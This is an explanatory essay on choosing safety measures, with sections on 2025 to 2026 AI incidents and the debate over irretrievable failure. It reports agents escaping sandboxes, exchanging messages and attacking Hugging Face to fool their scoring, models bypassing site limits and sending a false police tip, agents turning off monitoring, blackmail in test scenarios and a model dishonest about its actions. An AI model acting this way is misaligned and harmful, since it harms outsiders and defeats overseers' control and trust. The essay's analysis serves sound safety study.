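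It also uses hindsight on purpose, because a team that imagines a failure looks for facts it already knows that fit, much as Fischhoff's students did.

The evidence for pre-mortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, citing a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. But that experiment measured the number and kinds of reasons people gave, and didn't establish that the reasons were right. It also suggested that treating the outcome as certain helps, and that imagining it in the past adds little. Later, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had people assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, such as listing its strengths and weaknesses. That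 would be useful for an overconfident team, but it doesn't show that people had found the plan's real weaknesses or would have made a better plan.

A pre-mortem at Waymo might have turned up the power cut that stranded its cars in San Francisco, along with several dozen other possible failures. The method doesn't give probabilities, and it may distort people's estimates of them, because a failure probably seems more likely to people after they have explained it in detail. It makes sense to add the failures to the list and have somebody else estimate how likely each one is.

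The stories can also show where fixes overlap. If ten people write their reasons separately and seven of the stories depend on the same overloaded team or gateway, that team or gateway could probably contribute to many different accidents, even if none of the seven stories comes true.

### Spending without a prediction

Some researchers would put less effort into prediction and more into noticing trouble early and dealing with it, whatever its cause. Resilience engineering, which Hollnagel and Woods helped found in the 2000s, is the study of how organisations keep working when something unexpected happens. Hollnagel lists four abilities an organisation needs: to respond to what happens, to monitor what could soon become a problem, to learn from experience, and to anticipate what may come later.

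Hollnagel later broadened the idea in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014). Under Safety-I, his name for the usual approach, a system is safe if as few things as possible go wrong, so people study accidents and remove their causes. Under Safety-II, it is safe if as many things as possible go right, so people study ordinary work, especially the small adjustments workers make to keep an imperfect system running. Hollnagel thinks the same adjustments lead to success on most days and to an accident on a few, so a rule that forbids them might remove more safety than it adds.

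Leveson, the MIT engineer who wrote about the crash near Cali, objected in a 2020 reply that Safety-I is a caricature, because engineers in industries such as aviation have analysed designs for dangers before any accident since the middle of the last century. She seems right about the history, but Hollnagel's description is easy to recognise in company meetings after an outage, where people ask only how to prevent the same outage from happening again.

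The reason to spend on response is that it doesn't require guessing which failure comes next. Suppose the company with 100 to spend has an expected loss of 150 a year from failures other than C's, bringing the total to 250. It can now also buy fix R, a trained response team with good alarms and tested backups, which costs 50 and cuts the harm from every failure by 10%.

| Chance of C's failure | Best set without R | Best set with R |
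|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | B, C and E, removing 28 | C and R, removing 43 |
| 0.05% a year | A, B and D, removing 14.5 | B, E and R, removing 23.2 |

R belongs in the best set either way, so the company can buy it without settling the argument about C. It would be worth buying even if it cut the harm by only 5%. Unlike an estimate of 0.5% a year, R can also be tested in an exercise, where the company switches something off and times how long people take to notice and restore it. Canva's engineers worked out how to block their site's traffic during an outage, and a rehearsal would probably have got the site back sooner.

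Still, this argument depends heavily on the 10% figure, and good evidence for it is scarce. Most research on resilience consists of case studies, often of people who coped well, and these are as prone to hindsight bias as accident reports. Spare capacity is also easy to cut, because a response team with nothing to do looks like waste to whoever sets the budget.

Adding up the benefits of R across all failures assumes that the failures come one at a time, but a response team can be overwhelmed when many come together. Waymo's remote assistants were a general-purpose defence of this kind. They could help a car with almost any problem, but could not keep up when hundreds of cars needed them at once.

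R also works only if there is time to act and something left to restore. If the failure that C addresses would destroy the company within minutes, R won't help. The company in the example should still buy R for the other failures, but C would then be the only fix on the list that affects the worst possible outcome.

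## What AI developers fixed after incidents in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of their own incidents. These accounts are detailed enough to compare what each company knew beforehand with the fixes it chose afterwards.

### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first notice about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

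In a fuller review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the fault to a combination of changes. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's answers and adjust the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check. Cook describes this kind of failure.

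OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. But no test in the release process measured it, and nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it. Some of these testers said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI decided not to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and a week after the release it called this the wrong decision.

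The testers' warning was much weaker than Thiokol's before the *Challenger* launch, because the testers identified neither the fault nor the conditions in which it would matter. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year. If testers had felt uneasy about all five and the first four had turned out fine, ignoring their doubts the fifth time was a reasonable risk. In its review, OpenAI did not report how often testers had doubts about earlier updates.

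A better criticism is that the user trial could not have settled this doubt. People often like being flattered, so a flattering model will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether people like it. Staff who had been discussing sycophancy could have worked that out before the launch. Waiting a week or two to look into the testers' unease would also have done the company very little harm.

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also decided that behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, could block a launch even when the figures looked good, and it promised to give more weight to testers' impressions. It could also have given the thumbs-up score less weight, or released the update to a slowly growing share of users instead of to everyone within about a day.

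The sycophancy tests can catch only one fault, while the 2025 rule about blocking launches covers many. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches. The rule may have mattered in autumn 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI might have cancelled the release without the rule, but it was at least the kind of decision the rule was meant for.

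### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran them as agents, meaning each copy of a model worked through a long task by itself, using software tools. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it away from the internet and the other agents. The tasks came from a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent is given a known flaw in a program and must prove that it can exploit it.

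Hundreds of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

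Some of the tasks were impossible because the benchmark unintentionally included flaws that nobody could exploit. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks. Within hours they could produce the correct answer to any task without doing the work. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring system would also check how they had got the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on such a check, and the answers would have passed.

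One step toward this attack was the false assumption that a check existed. No review of the sandbox would have listed this assumption as a safety flaw.

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert went off on 19 July, and a day later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

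### What OpenAI knew before July

OpenAI had long known about the danger in general terms. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) listed "Undermining Safeguards" among the abilities that might lead to severe harm but did not yet meet the company's criteria for regular tracking. The *Preparedness Framework* itself required safeguards before release for models with dangerous abilities at the "High" level, and during development only for those at the "Critical" level. In December 2025 the company said it was assuming that new models could reach the High level (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). The framework therefore required safeguards mainly at release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

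In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a sandbox and reached the internet, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). A researcher had told the model to try to escape.

The warnings inside OpenAI were more specific. A team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox in late May, and nobody stopped the evaluation after an alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. According to the contents list of OpenAI's technical report, agents compromised an internal service in early July, which caused an outage. The July agents used the same service to exchange messages.

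The attack needed several conditions, and each suggests a fix. The right-hand column below draws on Forlini's article, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

| What the attack needed | A fix that would have removed it | What OpenAI says it did |
|---|---|---|
| Agents shared a service through which they could exchange messages | Give each agent its own copy | Removed shared services that might be vulnerable |
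| The agents had a way to reach the internet | Run the tests on machines with no connection | Trains its most advanced models without live internet access |
| Nobody noticed for days | Monitor the agents and stop the run after a serious alert | Monitors all training and tests in which models as capable as those in the attack use tools |
| Training had sometimes rewarded exploits | Repair those training tasks | Has patched most of the cases it has found, but says some still slip through |

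OpenAI could also have made two fixes unrelated to security. It could have removed the impossible tasks or told the agents how it would score them. It found that agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to spend on a task that might be impossible. The benchmark's makers had already suspected that a few of the tasks were impossible, so someone could have thought to remove them before July. Removing them would probably have been cheaper than any fix in the table, but it would have done less against other kinds of failure.

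METR's account is the best outside evidence, but OpenAI set its scope. METR could investigate only events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope also excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions without the report noting it. The report is therefore strong on what the agents did during one week but contains little about why OpenAI did not act in May and June, partly because of its limited scope, as with the Optus review. According to The Decoder, METR has since asked AI companies to record such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

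### Two pauses and a halt system

OpenAI's later measures followed different events, and people often run them together.

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let some of this work resume under tighter controls. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Help Net Security attributes this to the break-in and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI insisted that the measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

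On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical abilities, and its framework required safeguards during development at that level. So both the incident and a rule the company had written in advance gave it reason to act. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have paused because of the rule alone.

The measures required more computing and interrupted research. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company also had to move its research to more secure systems, and many projects stayed paused during the move. OpenAI said it would move safety and alignment work first, so some safety research was also delayed.

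The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra at about the same time, but that was a separate decision about a different model.

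*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November to halt research jobs. Every job gets an identification number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a monitor or a person has ended the job, Control Room refuses the request. The last output comes at most 35 seconds after the order to stop. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all jobs, which is safer than letting them continue unchecked. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, an argument with evidence that the work is safe.

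Control Room would have done little by itself in July. OpenAI took about a week to discover the attack, so cutting the time needed to stop a job from an hour to 35 seconds would hardly have mattered. In June, someone could have stopped the evaluation after the alert but didn't. The halt system is useful only if monitoring catches the problem and a person or an automatic rule then triggers a halt. The faster halt could matter a lot in a fast-moving failure that OpenAI does notice.

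OpenAI wrote in November that events in July had shown why it should not rely on sandboxes alone. It now describes several layers of protection, and it has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the sandboxes, which is a better test than waiting for an accident. But the layers may not fail independently, because the monitors are AI models too, and a model that is good at escaping sandboxes might also be good at avoiding a monitor.

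### Anthropic's models on real websites

Anthropic began reviewing the records of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, after finding that models might have reached the internet. The incidents involved three models, and the earliest dated from April, according to a post by Anthropic's red team, the group that tests its models by attacking them.

Anthropic's first search missed a set of records, including a fourth incident from January, which the company found in August while collecting records to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Anthropic also built a system that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, as described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic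 said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On 9 October Anthropic reported more incidents, this time outside cybersecurity tests. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Models submitted real forms, used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, and reached public data that normally costs money. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the incidents much less serious than the earlier ones.

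In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police a tip with invented information. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police department called the delay unacceptable.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in anywhere or sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. That omission looks obvious afterwards, but nobody could list every unwanted thing a model might do on random web pages. An instruction not to submit forms might not have been enough either. In another test, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission, and it submitted the form anyway because it expected one more confirmation page.

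After Claude bypassed safeguards, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and moved some tests offline or dropped them. It changed its web tools to block unsafe actions and began to remove or repair training tasks that reward models for getting around restrictions. It is extending alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend, beyond coding to web search and computer use, according to ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

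In July, Anthropic cut off only its cybersecurity tests from the internet. This was understandable, because the incidents it knew about came from those tests, in which it had asked models to attack things. Cutting off all its tests would also have prevented it from measuring how well its models use the web. It would have come too late to stop the police tip, which the model sent on 18 July, five days before the review began. Searching the records of its other web tests in July would have been less disruptive and would probably have uncovered the tip weeks earlier. Anthropic could also have replaced real websites with copies, though in one October case the model submitted a real form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it.

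### Was the Hugging Face attack foreseeable?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and that the testing was a public nuisance, which in California law means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

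OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri also said the company had made a transparent effort to address the problem by publishing detailed reports and strengthening safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on either side's claims.

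The best evidence for the state is what OpenAI's staff saw in May, June and early July, when the company's own agents got out of its test environments weeks before the attack. Suppose the staff had expected one breach every 100 weeks but had little evidence for that figure, so that in the earlier formula *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 50 weeks. Two breaches in six weeks should have raised their estimate to 2.5/56, or about one every 22 weeks. OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents at once, which should have raised the estimate further.

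OpenAI concedes in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. That phrase is too generous to the company about the May sighting, because a team saw the signal at the time. Hindsight may still make the sighting look more important than it did in May.

There is also some evidence that the escape was hard to foresee. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the shared service, and the scale of the incident surprised experts. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called it "an absolutely wild incident" on Planned Obsolescence and wrote about what had surprised her. Her surprise is relevant because hindsight bias usually makes events seem more predictable than they were. But she may have been surprised by how the agents cooperated rather than by their escape.

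OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these are the company's own reports and not confirmed attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If staff knew about most of these incidents before July, they are strong evidence that the attack was foreseeable. If OpenAI found them afterwards by searching old records, as Anthropic did, they show only what it could have discovered. The incidents might also have made escapes seem normal, just as O-ring damage came to seem normal at NASA.

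OpenAI's reply can also be used both to defend and to criticize the company. If every major laboratory had the same problem, OpenAI was perhaps no more careless than its competitors. But a hazard that everyone in the industry knows about is easier to foresee.

Three kinds of record would help a court more than anyone's opinion now: how many other alerts OpenAI's staff received that June and how many were false, whether the people who saw the May behaviour told those running the July tests, and what losses delaying the tests would have caused. The state may struggle to get these records. It says in its complaint that OpenAI has answered subpoenas mostly with public information and heavily edited documents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

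On the public evidence, it is too strong to call the attack, in which hundreds of agents cooperated to break into a particular company, "entirely foreseeable". By early July, though, it was foreseeable that some agents would get out again, which was enough reason to delay the tests until OpenAI had closed the gaps. A delay would probably have been much less disruptive than the pauses that followed. The state's claim that OpenAI misled the public depends less on foresight. If the company was assuring people that its tests were strictly controlled after its staff had seen models reach the internet, the assurance was misleading whether or not anyone expected an attack.

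The state wants penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be up to $400,000, roughly the value of the computing credits METR used in its investigation. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total. The more important demand is a court order on how OpenAI tests its models, which Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* lists among the suit's aims.

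### Do narrow repairs generalise?

After an incident, a developer can train its model on cases like the one that went wrong. In earlier tests, AI models from several companies had sometimes taken harmful actions in fictional scenarios, including blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), tested several ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. Training a model on cases like the test improved its score on that test, but not its results on separate audits of its behaviour.

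Broader training carried over better to new situations. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although advising someone on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

Anthropic says its newer models no longer blackmail at all, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But a follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog describes other failures in new scenarios, such as altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. A model can therefore score perfectly on the old test and still misbehave elsewhere. The new failures don't mean the repair failed, and because researchers keep trying scenarios until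 they find failures, the number they publish is a poor guide to how often models misbehave.

Once a developer has trained a model on a test, the test can no longer show whether the underlying problem is gone. A similar limit applies to Anthropic's test of the blocking tools it built after its October report, in which the tools blocked every reported case. A tool that failed this test would be useless, but passing it is only weak evidence that the tool would block the next case, because Anthropic knew which cases the tools had to stop.

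A developer can get better evidence that a fix works by setting some incidents aside while building it. Suppose it builds a tool using half of its cases, and the tool then blocks all 20 of the cases set aside. The tool could still miss as many as 14% of such cases, because a tool with that miss rate would block 20 in a row about 5% of the time. New kinds of misbehaviour could also be harder to block than the old ones.

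The results on broader training may also not fully apply to incidents like July's, because they come from fictional dilemmas and audits of older models, not from agents working for days on impossible tasks. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned work, so teaching them more rules might not have helped. Training on the reasons for the rules might help more, but nobody has tested it on such long, impossible tasks.

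OpenAI's September incident allows a small comparison of two fixes outside the laboratory. The company had spent the summer isolating its research systems, but a model still got out through a configuration error. According to The Insider, a monitor detected the escape even though it was different from July's. Monitoring, the broader fix, caught what isolation had failed to prevent, but it required 20% more computing. In early October, however, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

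## Choosing AI safety measures when a failure might be irretrievable

An *irretrievable failure* is one after which no repair or second attempt is possible. OpenAI and Anthropic could learn from their incidents of 2025 and 2026 because the harm was limited and they could change things afterwards. Some researchers fear an irretrievable failure in which AI systems more capable than people take control and keep it. People have to choose among hundreds of possible safety measures before such a failure happens.

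### Hundreds of measures

The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues the dangers of AI and ways of reducing them. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), Saeri and colleagues extracted 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. They sorted the measures into four groups (governance, technical security, day-to-day operations and transparency) and 23 subgroups. Nobody could check whether all these measures work well together, since they form almost 345,000 pairs.

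Asking experts which measures are good doesn't shorten the list much. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey of 51 specialists on 50 safety practices, in which an average of 85% agreed with each practice. That gives a company that can adopt only ten of the 50 little help in choosing which ten.

Asking people to compare options is more useful. *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities* (O'Brien et al., 2025) had 53 specialists rate 105 research areas by importance and by tractability, meaning how likely further work was to make progress. Testing models for dangerous abilities and monitoring AI agents both ranked near the top. But there were twice as many areas as specialists, so few specialists can have known any given area well. Neither rating covers cost. People who forecast attacks on software can check their forecasts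 every month, but nobody has a record of irretrievable AI failures to check these ratings against.

### How developers choose now

Developers rely partly on capability thresholds, such as the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's framework. An advantage over waiting for accidents is that the company decides in calm conditions what will make it act. Thresholds work only if the company measures its models' capabilities in time and follows its own rule.

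Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The third version, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examines in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls for a risk report every three to six months and a public plan of future safety work. It also gives senior executives, the board and the trust that helps govern the company a chance to veto big advances in capability. Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so Mowshowitz advises readers to treat it as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Nathan Calvin, whose complaints are listed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that this version drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop, whatever competitors do, if the company can't show that the risk is under control.

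Flexibility can be useful because a rule from 2023 might require expensive safeguards against the wrong danger. But a company that can rewrite its rule will be deciding whether to stop when stopping is most expensive. Thiokol's managers were in that position the night before the *Challenger* launch, and within half an hour they withdrew their recommendation not to launch.

Developers also choose safety measures by how soon they could help. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team would concentrate on safety work that could be useful within 18 months, instead of trying to explain networks completely. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating a network's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic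 already uses tools that do this in some of its monitors, though the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be a main defence. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, described a comparable shift towards tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

A short horizon makes sense if the danger may arrive soon. Suppose one project would take five years and cut the risk of disaster by 30%, while another would take one year and cut it by 5%. If there's a 70% chance that the dangerous moment is more than a year away, but only a 10% chance that it's more than five years away, the long project cuts the risk by 3% on average and the short one by 3.5%. If the chance of having five years rises to 20%, the long project's average cut rises to 6%, which makes it clearly better. So the choice depends heavily on a forecast of when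 the danger will arrive, and anything that slows AI development makes long research projects more valuable. Since the forecast may be wrong, there is also a reason for somebody to keep working on the long projects even when it favors short ones.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay,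 and that six weeks was a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

This was prevention without a failure, which organisations seldom fund. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated its median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at two to three days (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

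The estimate comes from the group's forecasting model, in which AI speeds up its own improvement by helping with AI research. Lifland compared the pause with another measure in Amodei's essay, a waiting period before a company may use each new model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
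|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Their result is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it would share any error in the model.

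The pause has so little effect because research continues during it. Anthropic's researchers lose only the extra help that the delayed model would have given them. If, for illustration, that model would have made their work 6% faster, getting it six weeks late would set them back about 6% of 42 days, or two and a half days. Gould and Bostock make a similar point about the waiting periods. Researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The waiting periods have a larger effect than the pause because they apply to every new model, so the small losses add up.

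Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. More importantly, it measures only postponement, whereas Anthropic's stated purpose was to get safety work done. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. If the six weeks are enough to keep thieves from getting the next model, the pause was worthwhile even if it postponed nothing, though it achieved very little if Anthropic would have done the same work in those weeks anyway.

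Outsiders can't easily tell which. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining begins. The post still concludes that the company moved something, because its October stock-market filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The filing is reasonable evidence that the delay happened, but not that it changed how safe the next model will be.

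### The argument that learning from failure is not enough

Yudkowsky, whose argument about warnings appeared in the discussion of *Challenger*, thinks all of this falls far short. His essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares building superintelligence (ASI) to projects in which people got only one try. It uses three historical cases, each to argue against a different hope.

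People may hope to correct mistakes later, but a mistake can destroy the means of correcting it. NASA's Viking 1 lander, launched in 1975, worked on Mars for six years. Its engineers expected faults that nobody could reach to repair, so they designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive signals from Earth, including a correction.

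Careful testing and good science can also fail to find a problem in time. Mars Observer, an $813 million probe launched in 1992, went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser leaked through a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine was about to be used. NASA understood the physics and chemistry, had flown earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

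The last hope is that lessons from smaller or earlier problems will carry over. France began building the Maginot Line of forts in 1929, using lessons from the First World War. Its commanders left the Ardennes forest weakly defended because they expected a German army to take at least three days to cross it, and probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed faster, and the French learned of their mistake too late to prevent defeat.

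Yudkowsky argues that any theory of how to survive an AI that could kill everyone has to come from experiments on AIs that couldn't, because nobody would survive to learn from a failed experiment on the dangerous kind. But the safe experiments can't reproduce the danger of the real situation. A person who handles ten dollars honestly may not be honest with a billion, because they can tell which sum is worth stealing. A capable AI might similarly behave well until it has a chance of winning.

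Taking many small recoverable steps doesn't change this. A shoe company can redesign its shoes as often as it likes but usually gets only one chance to survive as a business. Yudkowsky thinks a clever plan for avoiding ruin, such as having several superintelligent systems watch each other, doesn't help either, because there is still no second attempt if the whole plan fails.

The cases show that a project can fail despite planning, testing and experience, but they can't show how often it will. Yudkowsky chose them after they had failed, as reviewers choose the memo whose warning came true. Viking 1 also landed safely on its first attempt, and its software link was useful for years before the fatal update, though NASA had expected the lander to operate for only about 90 days. Mars Observer was irretrievable only as a mission, since NASA sent another probe with copies of several of its instruments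 four years later, and that probe reached Mars. Yudkowsky notes that the failure was final for scientists who had staked their careers on the mission but not for humanity. A failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to try again.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made a related argument. If developers can build an AI, see what goes wrong and fix it, they will probably do so anyway, because they want a product that works. Disaster is then most likely where this process fails, for example because AI improves too fast, or because an AI looks fine to the people checking it when it isn't. Wentworth concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on those cases, even though most of the visible problems are elsewhere.

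Wentworth's rule relies on a weak assumption, that developers will fix the problems they can see. OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet in May 2026, and the company still launched the July tests. Automatic train brakes took fifty years. A disaster could also result from a visible problem that everybody left for later, and the rule would give such problems too little attention.

### How much smaller failures teach

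Paul Christiano, who co-invented a widely used method of training AI on human feedback, replied to an earlier list of Yudkowsky's arguments in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky often conflated this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano rejected that claim because researchers can build small models of the failures they fear and see which remedies work, as in other sciences. He worried more that nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds the dangerous system. He thought this made the institutional problem much harder but the scientific one only somewhat harder.

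The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), stressed that people still learn from failures they can recover from. He also separated several situations that "first critical try" can describe. A single AI might be able to take over alone, or a group of AIs might be able to do so only by cooperating. These situations call for different defences, since keeping AIs from exchanging messages would help only in the second.

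Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, expressed a similar view in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay. Marks expects a limited series of critical moments, each with some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, until people either fail or hand over to AIs that can manage the situation. Work with weaker AIs can lower the chance each time by improving alignment, making the world harder to attack, and producing useful research. If there are five such moments with a 10% chance of catastrophe each, the total risk is about 41%. If preparation halves the chance each time, the total falls to about 23%, which is a large improvement but still far more risk than aerospace engineers would accept.

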